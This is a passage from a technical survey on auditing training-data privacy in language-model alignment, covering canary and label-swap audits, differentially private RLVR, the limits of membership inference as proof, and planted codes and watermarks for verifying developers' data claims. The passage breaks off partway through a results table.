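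The figures for temperature 2 also give a rough lower bound on ε. At an FPR of 1%, the test flagged about 981 planted canaries and 30 held-back ones, so 97% of its positive guesses were right. If one treats the random split as coin flips and the number of guesses as fixed in advance, the one-run theorem gives an ε of at least 3.2 for ten copies together. The limits for single copies add up, so the certified value for one copy is a tenth of that, 0.32. A record trained on for ten passes still counts as one record, and its leakage might be closer to the higher figure, but this experiment used a single pass.

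Mitchell and colleagues also reran the older pair-counting attack on the same text and got values of μ between 0.11 and 0.27 with ten copies. Most of these values are hard to distinguish from chance, because the estimate is the largest value over many thresholds, so even a useless test scores above zero, and the standard error at the strictest thresholds is about 0.13. The rerun put the attack at a disadvantage, since it originally compared several sets of sampled text from models trained with different canaries.

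Read literally, the pseudocode for the new audit adds the planted canaries to the second model's training data, which would make the audit circular. But the written description mentions only the sampled emails. The modest scores for random tokens support the written description, since a model trained directly on the canaries should do far better.

All the training emails had the same prompt, "Write an email thread with 1 message", so a tester who used that prompt was sampling directly from the fine-tuning distribution. The health assistant's 50,000 preference pairs have thousands of different prompts, and a tester would have to find prompts that produce similar answers. The canaries were also demonstrations, which the model was trained to reproduce. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much a model's outputs would reveal about its training data after DPO or PPO.

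### Swapping labels after training

Planting canaries means changing the training data, which can take a lot of work in a large production system. In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) leave the data unchanged and add the randomness the audit needs afterwards. Their audit applies to labels, such as the category of an image or whether a user clicked on an advertisement.

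The developer trains the model as usual. A second model, the proxy, predicts a label for each training example without having seen the true label, and the auditor samples a substitute label from the proxy's predicted probabilities. For each example, the auditor flips a coin to decide whether to show the attacker the true label or the substitute. The attacker queries the trained model and guesses which label he was shown. If the substitutes are realistic, nobody can do better than 50% without the trained model, and the auditor can convert any higher accuracy into a lower bound on ε.

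The attacker's score for a label is the trained model's probability for it minus the proxy's, multiplied by a weight that is larger when the proxy assigns the label a low probability. Suppose the trained model gives "dog" 90% and the proxy gives it 40%. The difference is 0.5 and the weight is $(1-0.4)^2 = 0.36$, so the score is 0.18. If the proxy had given "dog" 85%, the score would be about 0.001. The attacker guesses on the most extreme scores and abstains on the rest.

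The audit's accuracy depends on the quality of the proxy. If the proxy makes recognisable mistakes, the attacker can spot the substitutes without using the trained model, and the audit counts this as leakage. The theorem allows for a known maximum distance between the proxy's labels and real ones, but the resulting bound is weaker. Kalemaj and colleagues recommend setting the distance to zero if the proxy is the best available predictor, which is a reasonable assumption, though the auditor cannot prove it.

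One study tested several private training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and on Criteo, a set of advertising records. With a claimed ε of 1, the measured lower bounds on ε were 0.43 to 0.90 on the images and 0.34 to 0.61 on the advertising records. With no privacy protection, they were only 2.13 to 2.53 on the images and 1.31 to 1.60 on the advertising records.

To use this audit on preference labels, the auditor would treat the prompt and both responses as known and the nurse's choice as the label. The proxy could be a reward model trained on other pairs that the same nurses judged. If the reward model were trained on the general public's choices instead, its choices might be easy to tell from the nurses' choices. The developer would also have to give the auditor the true labels.

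Only contested pairs would provide much evidence. If nurses prefer one answer 90% of the time and the proxy reflects this, the true choice and the substitute differ in 18% of cases, compared with 50% for an evenly divided pair. The attacker would also need a replacement for the class probabilities. With logits from a DPO model and its reference, he could compute the model's implied reward for each response. With text alone, he could ask the assistant many times which response is better and use how often it picks each one. It is an open question whether those answers would reveal anything about one nurse's choice.

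### Auditing a finished model from known examples

In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) audit whole records without planting data or retraining the model. The auditor starts with examples known to be in the training data and others known not to be. The two groups usually differ in other ways too, as they do in WikiMIA, and an uncorrected audit counts those differences as leakage.

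The correction starts from the propensity score $\pi(x)$, the chance that example $x$ is a member, judged only from its content. By Bayes' rule, the evidence from the content and the evidence from the model add up:

$$\log\frac{\Pr[\text{member}\mid x,\text{model}]}{\Pr[\text{non-member}\mid x,\text{model}]} = \log\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)} + \text{evidence from the model}.$$

Under differential privacy with δ = 0, the last term is at most ε. The auditor estimates the first term with a separate classifier that never queries the audited model. She then discards some of the attacker's correct guesses at random, keeping each with probability

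$$b(x) = \exp\left(-\left|\log\frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}\right|\right).$$

She keeps all correct guesses about examples with a propensity of 50%, a quarter of those at 80%, and about 1% of those at 99%. The remaining guesses can count as evidence about the model.

Cebere and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text for up to 200 passes. The members were 64-token passages from the training data, and a separate copy of GPT-2 generated the non-members. Classifiers that saw only the passages told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. After 150 passes, the uncorrected audit gave a μ of 1.86, while the corrected lower bound was 0.67 to 0.76, depending on how they estimated the propensity. After 37 passes, the figures were 0.73 uncorrected and 0.17 to 0.21 corrected. The correction removed more than half of the apparent leakage in both cases.

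The audit cannot detect leakage if members (texts in the training data) and non-members are too different. An earlier study used Enron emails as members and spam as non-members. Classifiers could tell these apart with an AUC of about 0.98 without access to the audited model, and the lower bound on leakage was zero after correcting for this. The model might still have memorised the Enron emails, but this comparison could not show it.

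The method also assumes that the auditor knows each example's status for certain, that the examples are independent, and that she has not underestimated how different the groups are. Nobody can confirm the last assumption from the data, though a critic can refute it by building a better classifier. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the propensity model with the result. Their attack uses perplexity, which requires logits, and they warn that restricted access may leave too little signal for a useful bound.

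For preference data, an auditor would need pairs that the developer admits using and similar pairs that it did not use. A public preference dataset could supply both if the developer trained on a known part of it. To audit only the labels, she could show the attacker each pair with either the recorded choice or the opposite one. The propensity would then be the chance that an informed reader could guess the recorded choice. If that chance is 90%, she would keep one correct guess in nine. The label audit would need its own proof, because the published theorem concerns the presence of whole records.

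### Private training for preferences and reinforcement learning

A developer can also limit leakage by training with differential privacy. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) describes three ways to do this with preference data.

One way to protect alignment data is to train the reward model privately. The privacy guarantee then also covers the language model tuned against it, provided the private data is used nowhere else. Some versions protect everything one user contributed. A second way is to add noise to the language model's updates during DPO or PPO. One version for PPO protects a prompt and the single response the model writes to it. A third way is to train a text generator privately, sample synthetic instructions from it, and use those for ordinary alignment. This is close to the setting of the text audit by Mitchell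 and colleagues, so an auditor could plant canaries in the generator's training data and look for them in the synthetic instructions.

The unit of protection can matter more than the value of ε. If 40 nurses judge 50,000 pairs, each nurse makes 1,250 choices on average. If training protects each pair with an ε of 8 and a δ of zero, the guarantee for all of one nurse's choices is an ε of 10,000, which is no meaningful protection. For a patient who asked three questions, the guarantee would be an ε of 24.

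For RLVR, Zhao and colleagues developed what they believe is the first method with a differential privacy guarantee. The guarantee covers each prompt together with its reference answer. GRPO compares several answers to each prompt, eight here, so the prompt influences the model through all of them. The method therefore combines the eight updates before it applies DP-SGD's limit on update size and adds noise. If it limited each answer's update separately, removing one prompt could change the total by eight times as much, and the same guarantee would need eight times as much noise.

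With an ε of 8, the private method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on competition mathematics from 49.1% to 51.6%, and on school mathematics from 70.7% to 74.3%. About half of the gain on competition mathematics came from better formatting of answers. The two gains were 85% and 90% of those from ordinary GRPO in earlier runs, but on common-sense questions the private method achieved only 45% of ordinary GRPO's gain.

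An ε of 8 still permits a very good membership test, with a TPR almost 3,000 times the FPR. DIBA's best result on an unprotected model was a ratio of 154, so a test that did equally well on the private model would not contradict the guarantee.

Zhao and colleagues audited their method once. They replaced 1,000 of 6,988 training prompts with canaries, of which a random 532 were present and 468 absent, in a run with a claimed ε of 5.04. The lower bound was zero, which they say does not show how tight their guarantee is. They leave a more powerful audit to future work. One weakness of this audit was that each present canary had a 16% chance of never being used in training. Their account of private preference training covers the methods' guarantees but reports no measured leakage for any method.

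### Comparing claimed and measured values

Some of these numbers are less reliable than their confidence levels suggest, because the researchers chose the best result after seeing the scores. Kalemaj and colleagues tried 100 numbers of guesses and reported the highest ε, though they got similar results with a fixed number. Mitchell and colleagues took the highest μ over many thresholds and, when they compared the two text audits, over the second model's training as well. Their figures are therefore estimates, not certified bounds.

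Dorseuil and colleagues show how much the choice of threshold can matter by repeating an audit of an image classifier whose last layer was fine-tuned with differential privacy. The attacker in this audit sees only finished models. For a claimed ε of 1, the average bound was 0.63 when the best threshold was chosen afterwards and 0.16 when the threshold was chosen validly. For a claimed ε of 10, the bound fell only from 9.14 to 8.06. Cebere and colleagues correct a separate problem, which arises when the two groups of records being compared differ in date or source, and either problem can occur without the other.

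The table below gives ε where the researchers report it and μ otherwise. The two scales are interchangeable only if the curve is Gaussian. In that case, a μ of 0.67 would correspond to an ε of about 2.8 at a δ of 0.00001.

| Audit | What the tester reads from the target | Claimed ε | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues, ten copies | Logits | None | μ = 7.17 (the maximum) |
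| Same, sampled emails | Text | None | μ up to 2.52 |
| Same, sampled emails, three copies | Text | None | μ up to 0.70 |
| Same, very weak privacy, one copy | Logits | Over 80 million | μ above 1.35 |
| Kalemaj and colleagues, images | Class probabilities | 1 | ε = 0.43 to 0.90 |
| Same | Class probabilities | 10 | ε = 1.86 to 2.22 |
| Same, advertising records | Class probabilities | 8 | ε = 1.26 to 1.48 |
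| Cebere and colleagues, GPT-2 | Logits | None | μ = 0.67 to 0.76 |
| Dorseuil and colleagues, corrected | Finished classifiers' scores | 1 | ε = 0.16 |
| Same | Finished classifiers' scores | 10 | ε = 8.06 |
| Zhao and colleagues, RLVR canaries | The developers' own test | 5.04 | ε = 0 |

The very weak guarantee in the fourth row comes from an experiment in which Mitchell and colleagues added a tiny amount of noise to training. The proven μ was about 13,000, or 572 under less pessimistic assumptions, and neither offers meaningful protection. Yet only the canaries written at a raised or moderate temperature gave a measured μ above 1.35, which is equivalent to identifying 75% of members at an FPR of 25%. Every older type of canary gave a μ below 1.35, so an auditor who had used only those might have concluded that the training was reasonably private.

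Low measured bounds also make it hard to check a developer's privacy claim. On the advertising records, Kalemaj and colleagues measured lower bounds on ε of 1.26 to 1.48 for models with a claimed ε of 8, and 1.31 to 1.60 for models trained without privacy protection. An auditor who measured 1.4 could not tell whether the developer had used private training, even with access to the class probabilities and true labels.

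## Why a membership score does not prove training, and what can

An audit with planted canaries works because the auditor decides at random which records enter the training data. Someone who suspects that a finished model was trained on their data usually had no such control. Suppose a patient believes that the health assistant was trained on a question she posted to a forum, and a membership test gives the question a high score. To win a dispute with the company, she needs a training data proof, which is evidence that would convince a third party such as a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that no membership score can provide this proof for ordinary data, however good the test.

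### The missing false positive rate

A high score is convincing only if a model that never trained on the question would be unlikely to produce it. The patient therefore has to show that her test has a low false positive rate (FPR).

To define this rate precisely, Zhang and colleagues imagine that the company has collected a dataset $D$ that includes her question $x$. The company then flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove $x$ before training. The null hypothesis is that it removed $x$. If $T(f,x)$ is the test's score for $x$ on a model $f$, and $S$ is the set of scores that she treats as positive, the false positive rate is

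$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\big[\,T(f,x) \in S\,\big].$$

This is a share of models trained without her question, not of records, just as it is in an audit that retrains the model many times.

The patient can't measure that share. She has only one model, and whether it trained on her question is in dispute. She doesn't know the rest of the data or the training procedure, so she can't train comparable models without her question. Even if she knew both, she would have to pay for many large training runs. The company can always reply that its model would have given the same score even if it hadn't trained on her question.

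The usual shortcut is to keep the model fixed and vary the record, by running the test on texts the model was not trained on and counting the false positives. This can give the wrong false positive rate even if the texts are well chosen. Suppose the patient's question is easy to predict for half of all models trained without it, but every other question outside their training data is hard to predict for all of them. The test would then produce no false positives on the other questions, although its false positive rate for her question is 50%.

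The argument doesn't apply to researchers who train their own models, since they can measure the error rate directly. Even when the error rate is unknown, a score can be a good reason to investigate a company further.

### Three substitutes for the missing models

Texts written after a model's training cutoff are the easiest non-members to find, but they differ from older texts in date and topic, the same flaw that undermines WikiMIA. A low false positive rate on questions about this year's flu vaccine does not reliably predict the rate on a question from 2021.

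Some researchers instead choose members and non-members that look alike, such as scientific papers from the month before and the month after the cutoff. This reduces the difference in date, but it limits the test to texts published close to the cutoff, which may be the wrong ones. If a developer with an April 2023 cutoff last copied the patients' forum in 2022, the test will find no trace of posts from March 2023, even if the developer used years of older posts. Recent texts have also had less time to spread across the web, so training data is less likely to contain several copies of them. The cutoff may also be unreliable. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include some material from after the official date, so some supposed non-members may be members.

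An author can also compare a published text with her unpublished drafts, as Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024. Final versions tend to be more polished than drafts, which may make them easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues raise a more serious problem, that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on encyclopedias, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. To measure the false positive rate, someone would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne across the whole web and train the model again.

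### Near neighbours and alternative histories

A test with a low overall false positive rate (FPR) can still have a high one among records that resemble a true member. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how an accused company could use this weakness at a trial. An auditor shows the judge a list of flagged records and a low FPR measured on her own data. The company responds with non-members that closely resemble the flagged records, which it can find in public data, generate, or make by slightly altering other non-members. In experiments on image classifiers, the FPR on such lookalikes was up to several thousand times the overall rate. A model represents similar inputs in similar ways, so non-members that closely resemble a member tend to get similar scores.

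Rezaei and Liu conclude that membership tests are better at finding a memorised group than at finding the exact record. Their test was harsh because it used deliberately altered images that nobody would come across by chance, and language models may behave differently. But alignment data naturally contains many similar records. If 40 patients asked whether they could take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, a high score for one patient's question may be due to the other 39.

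A developer accused of training on a record can also respond with a forged training log that omits it. Training changes the weights using one small batch of records at a time, and a log can list the batches and the weights after each step. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how to forge such a log by replacing the original batches with ones that omit the disputed record but would have changed the weights in almost the same way. A third party can recompute every step and find the log correct within a small tolerance. The method worked for at least 98.8% of the training images in one small dataset and 87.8% in another.

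A forged log shows only that the developer could have reached nearly the same model without the record. A judge could reasonably ask for logs that the developer had deposited with someone else during training. But if the model would have been almost the same either way, its outputs can't show whether the developer trained on the record. The forgery failed for outliers, records unlike the rest of the data, and Kong and colleagues proved a version of this limit on forgery for linear models. A random string is an outlier by design, so a developer should find it harder to forge a log that omits it.

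### Testing a whole dataset

Defenders of membership tests reply that it is a mistake to test one record at a time. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes combining weak signals from a whole dataset as a much easier statistical problem than judging a single record. Suppose members score 0.1 standard deviations higher than non-members on average. A single score is then almost no evidence of membership. But with 2,000 records in each group, the difference between the averages is about 3.2 times its standard error, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. Banaei and colleagues also distinguish testing a record from testing a dataset, and found that the amounts of evidence required differ by more than a factor of ten.

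Pooling also amplifies differences unrelated to training. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, randomly divided one blogger's posts into three groups and fine-tuned a model on one of them. They ran the standard dataset-level test on the other two, using one as the suspected training data and the other as the held-out comparison. In all five versions of the experiment, the test falsely indicated that the model had trained on the suspected group, with p-values of 0.002 or less. Each post supplied several passages, which the test treated as independent, so a chance difference in topic between the posts could count as evidence many times over.

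Their solution is to train a text generator on the suspected data and use its output as the held-out set. They then train one classifier to distinguish real passages from synthetic ones using only the text, and a second that also uses the suspected model's membership scores. If the second does better, they take this as evidence that the model was trained on the data. They report that this detects real training sets with few false positives. But the scores might also help because the model was trained on other text about the same subject. A model trained only on fan pages would probably still score a real passage of *Harry Potter* as more familiar than an imitation. The method also requires token probabilities.

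Other work changes the test's guarantee or the access it requires. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims to limit the share of false identifications among the records a test flags as training data. Its method is modelled on a standard statistical procedure that needs a valid p-value for each record, so it still needs comparable non-members. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) does not need output probabilities, but the tester must be able to fine-tune the suspected model briefly on some of the data.

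An owner who plans ahead can make a dataset-level test valid. Suppose a firm that sells preference pairs writes 10,000 of them, delivers a random half to a customer and withholds the rest. If all the pairs stay private, nobody can quote or imitate them online, and only chance or training on the delivered half can make a model treat the two halves differently. The patient can't do this because her question is already public.

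### Random draws and the rank lemma

Zhang and colleagues turn this use of randomness into a general test. An owner makes a set $\mathcal{X}$ of candidate records, draws one of them, $x$, and releases only that one. Later she scores every candidate with the suspected model. The rank of $x$ is the number of candidates, including $x$ itself, that score at least as high as $x$. She concludes that the model trained on $x$ if its rank is $k$ or better. The rank lemma states that

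$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of candidates. It has two conditions. The owner must have drawn $x$ uniformly, so that every candidate was equally likely. And if the model did not train on $x$, the draw must be independent of the model, including everything else in its training data.

To prove the lemma, take any model that did not train on $x$ and consider the group of candidates with rank $k$ or better. The lowest-scoring member's rank is at least the size of the group, because every other member scores at least as high. Its rank is also at most $k$, so the group has at most $k$ members. Since $x$ is equally likely to be any candidate regardless of the model, the chance that it belongs to the group is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This bound holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over the models that training could have produced.

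No retraining is necessary because the randomness comes from the owner's draw. The owner might draw a candidate that the model happens to predict well, but the lemma already accounts for that possibility.

A news site could satisfy both conditions by adding a random nine-digit number to each article. If the real number ranks in the top 1% of all possible numbers, the FPR is at most 1%. A random name for the hero of a famous novel would satisfy the first condition but not the second, since the name would spread across the web. A good canary therefore contains no information that people would want to repeat. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in a web page's code, where crawlers can read it but visitors can't.

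### A test with planted strings and text-only access

The following test is an illustration, not a published experiment. The model only has to pick a candidate from a list, so the test needs no scores from it.

The owner of the patients' forum chooses 20 posts. For each one, she writes a list of 100 made-up reference codes such as "tavik-88-moru", draws one at random and adds it to the post. She gives a notary the lists and a record of the codes she drew. When the health assistant is released, she shows it each post without its code, along with the 100 candidates for that post, and asks which one belongs there. She uses a new conversation for each post and accepts only one answer.

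If the codes have not influenced the model in any way, each answer has a 1 in 100 chance of being right. This is true even if the model always picks the first code or prefers codes that sound like medicines, provided the order of the list gives no hint. The 20 draws are independent, so the number of correct answers $C$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr[C \ge 4] = \sum_{j=4}^{20} \binom{20}{j}\, 0.01^{\,j}\; 0.99^{\,20-j} \approx 0.00004.$$

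Four or more correct answers would therefore occur by chance in about 4 of every 100,000 tests, three or more in about 1 of every 1,000, and two or more in about 1 of every 60.

Before the test, she must choose the wording of the question and the number of correct answers she will require. If she tried 20 wordings and reported only the best result, the chance of four or more correct answers could rise up to 20-fold, to just under 1 in 1,000. The assistant must also have no web search, because it could otherwise find the codes in the posts without having trained on them.

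The test can easily miss real training. If the model recognises one code in five and guesses the rest, it gets at least four right about 62% of the time. If it recognises one in ten, this falls to 17%. Repeating each code across several posts would help, since Mitchell and colleagues found canaries much easier to detect from generated text when they planted ten copies of each rather than three.

Repetition makes deduplication a bigger problem, because developers remove repeated text by searching for long identical passages or for documents that share many short word sequences. Deduplication might reduce ten copies of one post to one, but a short code in ten different posts is more likely to survive. A quality filter may remove codes that look like gibberish, and a program that extracts only the visible text of a page removes hidden ones. Developers may also have another model paraphrase the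 posts before training, which could delete every code.

These obstacles make the test miss training, but they do not make false accusations more likely. If the model gets no answers right, the developer may still have trained on the codes. A positive result doesn't show when the model saw the codes. Posts on a public forum could have entered the pretraining data, so an owner who wants to prove use in alignment should put the codes only in data she supplies for alignment.

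### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads the random draw over many ordinary words, so no single deletion removes it. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) mark a dataset by making certain pairs of words appear together more often. They draw 250 pairs at random as a secret key and have GPT-5 edit each record slightly. For example, in a question about protecting animals' habitats, GPT-5 replaced the words "activity" and "animals" and added "people" and "planet".

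The test prompts a model 20,000 times to write a question and measures how often words appear together in its output. It then calculates what share of all possible word pairs appear together unusually often. If 10% do, a random key should contain about 25 such pairs, and would contain 40 or more only about 0.2% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model whose output is independent of the key, for the same reason as the rank lemma.

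Huang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 marked questions from each of three benchmarks, using five keys for each combination of model and benchmark. At a significance level of 5%, their test detected the training in 58 of 60 runs. When the marked questions made up 3.3% of the training text, the median p-value was below 0.05 for all four models. At 0.7%, it was below 0.05 only for the two largest. Deleting words, substituting synonyms or inserting emoji weakened the signal, but the average p-value stayed below 0.01 in eight of nine tests. They acknowledge that a thorough enough rewrite can erase any watermark.

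*Leave No TRACE* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a method that watermarks a dataset by having a language model rewrite all of it. Where several next words are plausible, a secret key influences which one the model picks. The tester asks the suspected model the dataset's questions and checks whether its answers favour the same choices. She scores only the words that are hard for a separate open model to predict, because the watermark influences those most. On medical questions, the test gave a p-value of about $10^{-172}$ for a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama, but the evidence for a Phi model of similar size was much weaker, with a p-value of 0.05. In another experiment, the p-value rose from about $10^{-94}$ to $10^{-36}$ after the model trained further on a large unmarked dataset.

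The smallest of these p-values deserve little trust, because TRACE calculates them from a formula instead of comparing the real key with random ones. In 12 checks on models that had not trained on the marked data, no p-value was significant, but five rounded to 1.00. Correct p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the formula does not correctly describe how the scores vary. In these checks the error made p-values too high, which favours the accused developer, but another key could make them too low. TRACE detected 36 of the 60 models that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves.

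They found a clearer failure in another method, *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which needs the model's probabilities. The data owner publishes one watermarked rewording of each record, keeps others private, and tests whether the model assigns higher probability to the public versions. On models that had not trained on the data, the test gave false positives up to 15.8% of the time, against a nominal rate of 5%. The owner draws only a few keys for the whole dataset, so the public key may happen to produce slightly more predictable wording throughout, but the test counts every record as separate evidence.

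Watermarks can also show that a developer trained on another model's answers, which are a common source of demonstrations. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026. Their test compares the provider's real key with 999 decoys. For each key, they generate answers with the model watermarked under that key and compute how training on those answers would change the weights of a small open model. They compute the same changes for the suspected model's answers, remove the changes that answers from unmarked models also cause, and rank the keys by how closely their changes match the suspected model's. If the real key ranks first of the 1,000, the p-value is 0.001.

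The test was applied to 1,200 models trained on watermarked solutions to mathematics problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of the models when the watermark chose each token based on the previous one, and 45% when it used the previous three. An older text-only test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training solutions carried the watermark. It also failed on general chat prompts, so a tester has to guess which skill the developer copied. The watermark remained detectable after later reinforcement learning, but more fine-tuning on unmarked text weakened it considerably.

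Preference labels and rewards contain no text to watermark, so a mark has to influence the model's behaviour. In Li, Li and colleagues (2026), *Radioactive Feedback*, the owner of a scoring service adds 5% of the maximum score to good answers that follow a secret preference and subtracts 5% from good answers that go against it. The preference might be for solving programming problems from the top down. The model being trained writes its own answers and receives only the scores. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the test flagged all eight marked models and none of 40 unmarked models from other families.

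This result is weaker evidence than a test over random keys, because the p-value comes from ranking the suspected model among unmarked reference models. The p-value is valid only if the suspected model would otherwise behave like a random member of that group, and a developer could argue that its model just happens to prefer top-down solutions. Ranking codes instead wouldn't help much, because four preferences that can each go either way give only 16 codes, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/16. Li and colleagues also describe PreferCare, a 2025 method for marking a fixed preference dataset.

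### Long verbatim extraction

Someone whose data is already public can't add a random string or a watermark to the copies that developers have collected. She may still be able to get the model to reproduce a long passage of it. Zhang and colleagues express the strength of this evidence approximately as

$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|\mathcal{P}|}{|\mathcal{U}|},$$

where $|\mathcal{P}|$ is the number of prompts she might try and $|\mathcal{U}|$ is the number of plausible outputs. If a 50-token passage offered just two equally plausible choices at each token, there would be about $10^{15}$ possible passages. Even after a million prompts, the chance of an accidental match would be about one in a billion.

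The formula assumes that the plausible outputs are about equally likely, and nobody can count them exactly. It still helps identify weak cases, where few outputs are plausible. For example, the sequence "1, 2, 3, 4" has one obvious continuation, and a standard warning to consult a doctor has few common wordings. The owner must also have the passage beforehand, whereas Weiss had no original to compare with the document he got from Claude.

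A model can complete a passage word for word even if that exact passage was not in its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected 50-token training passages that the models completed exactly when given the first half. They then removed every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages. With a stricter filter that also removed partial matches, this fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining completions came from near-duplicates, shorter overlapping fragments or predictable patterns such as counting.

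Liu and colleagues also built fine-tuning datasets that made a model complete a chosen text even though the datasets shared no long sequence of words with it. Some of these datasets contained many short, overlapping fragments of the text. If data counts as containing a passage only when the two share a long sequence of words, a developer could truthfully deny that its data contained a passage it had trained the model to reproduce. In the patient's case, a long exact match would be strong evidence that her words reached the model in some form, but they could have come from someone else's copy of her post.

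## What an outside auditor can verify about alignment data

The patient in the previous section wanted to prove that a company had trained on her question. An auditor often starts instead with a statement by the developer. The maker of the health assistant might say that it did not train on a hospital's exam questions, or on any conversation whose author had opted out. The auditor wants to know which of these statements she could show to be false by questioning the assistant.

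### Five claims and what text can test

| Developer's claim | What could refute it | What could support it | What text cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| We left out this record or benchmark | The model recognises random strings planted in it, or recites a long, distinctive passage | A test that detects similar data the developer did use finds nothing | Use of a benchmark only to choose between versions of a model |
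| We did not train on opted-out conversations | The model recognises codes planted in them | It recognises codes only from opted-in accounts | Whether staff read or stored the conversations |
| Deleted data no longer influence the model | Planted codes survive the deletion | Deleted codes fall to chance while others remain detectable | Influence on the weights that never appears in text |
| Training met a stated ε | A certified lower bound above that ε | Very little | The upper bound itself |
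| The data came from this source | Another source's watermark or planted strings | The described source's own planted strings | Whether the list of sources is complete, and whether people consented |

An auditor can easily check which data a developer used if the developer publishes it. For example, anyone can search the Tülu 3 datasets to see whether Lambert and colleagues left out ShareGPT, as they said. With a closed model, the auditor needs something distinctive to look for. Some benchmark makers put a fixed random identifier in their files so that developers can filter them out of training data. A model that completes the identifier has almost certainly trained on text containing it, but that text may have been a web page that quotes the identifier without any of the benchmark's questions.

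The wording of an exclusion claim also matters, because a developer that filtered out exact copies of a benchmark may still have trained on paraphrases. The reinforcement learning test that gave nearly the same result on reworded prompts could not distinguish training on exact copies from training on paraphrases.

Opt-out promises usually have a start date and exceptions. When Anthropic began asking consumers in 2025 whether it could train on their chats, it told them that switching the setting off would not affect models it had already trained or training already under way. OpenAI said the ChatGPT opt-out covered new conversations. Both companies reserved the right to train on conversations that users submitted as feedback. Evidence that a model trained on an opted-out user's chat therefore contradicts such a promise only if the chat came after the opt-out and no exception applied.

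A developer that says it has deleted a record may mean that it won't train future models on the record, or that an existing model has lost what it learned from it. Anthropic's 2025 policy made the first claim about deleted conversations. The second claim is stronger, and requires the developer to retrain the model without the record or use "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove the record's influence. An auditor who sees only text outputs could not distinguish either method from a filter that blocks the record in outputs but leaves it in the weights.

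An auditor can calculate how much evidence would refute a stated differential privacy parameter ε. Suppose she flips a coin to decide whether to add each test record to the alignment data, then guesses each flip from the model's text and gets every guess right. With δ at zero, ten guesses are enough to reject a claimed ε of 1 at 95% confidence, while rejecting a claimed ε of 8 takes about 8,900. If her test gives a lower bound of 0.5 on ε, the true value could still be above 8.

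The auditor must also avoid rejecting a true claim. Cebere and colleagues point out that if her members and non-members differ in date, a careless audit can find leakage even in an algorithm whose output does not depend on its data, so its true ε is zero.

Claims about sources are easier to refute than to confirm. If a company says people wrote all its demonstrations, a watermark from another developer's model would be evidence against that claim, but testing for the watermark usually requires the other developer's secret key. If the company says it licensed preference pairs from a particular firm, strings planted in those pairs could show that it used some of them, but not that it used no other data.

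### What a negative result is worth

A developer's claim that it used none of 50,000 opted-out conversations is false if it used even one. A single positive result can therefore refute the claim, provided the auditor fixed the test in advance and knows its false positive rate. To support the claim, the auditor needs a test with high power, meaning one that would probably have found the conversations if the developer had used them.

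Suppose an auditor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the company used a particular record. The membership test on OLMo 2 described earlier detected 3.8% of training records at a false positive rate of 1%. If that test comes back negative, the probability that the company used the record falls from 50% to 49.3%. If the test detected 90% of training records at the same false positive rate, a negative result would lower the probability to 9%.

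An auditor rarely knows the statistical power of a test on a closed model. She might have measured it on an open model trained on similar data, but the closed model may be larger, or may have been trained on the record fewer times or through reinforcement learning instead of imitation. Any of these differences could make the same test much weaker or stronger.

When an auditor has only a model's text outputs, the result of a dispute over its training data can depend on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test and compares the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which the other side has to overcome. If the law presumes that a developer excluded certain data as it claims, a weak test will rarely overturn that presumption. If the law presumes the opposite, the developer has to show that it left the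 data out, and its model's text will rarely be enough to show this.

### An audit with opted-out and opted-in accounts

An auditor can measure the power of her test as part of the audit. The following illustrative design reuses the planted codes from the previous section.

An auditor opens 200 accounts with a health assistant and opts a random 100 of them out of training. For each account, she makes up a list of 100 reference codes, picks one at random, and includes it in an ordinary conversation about an appointment. She deposits the lists, the chosen codes and the training settings with a notary. The conversations in the two groups are otherwise alike, and she gives no feedback on any of them because feedback might trigger an exception to the opt-out.

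When the company releases its next model, she shows it each conversation with the code removed and asks which of the 100 candidates belongs there. She does this from a new account with web search and memory switched off. Many assistants can look up a user's earlier chats, so the model could find the code from the original account without having trained on it.

As in the earlier test, codes that had no influence on the model should produce about one correct answer per 100. Three possible results show how the groups work together:

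| Correct, opted in | Correct, opted out | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 6 of 100 | The opt-out claim is false |
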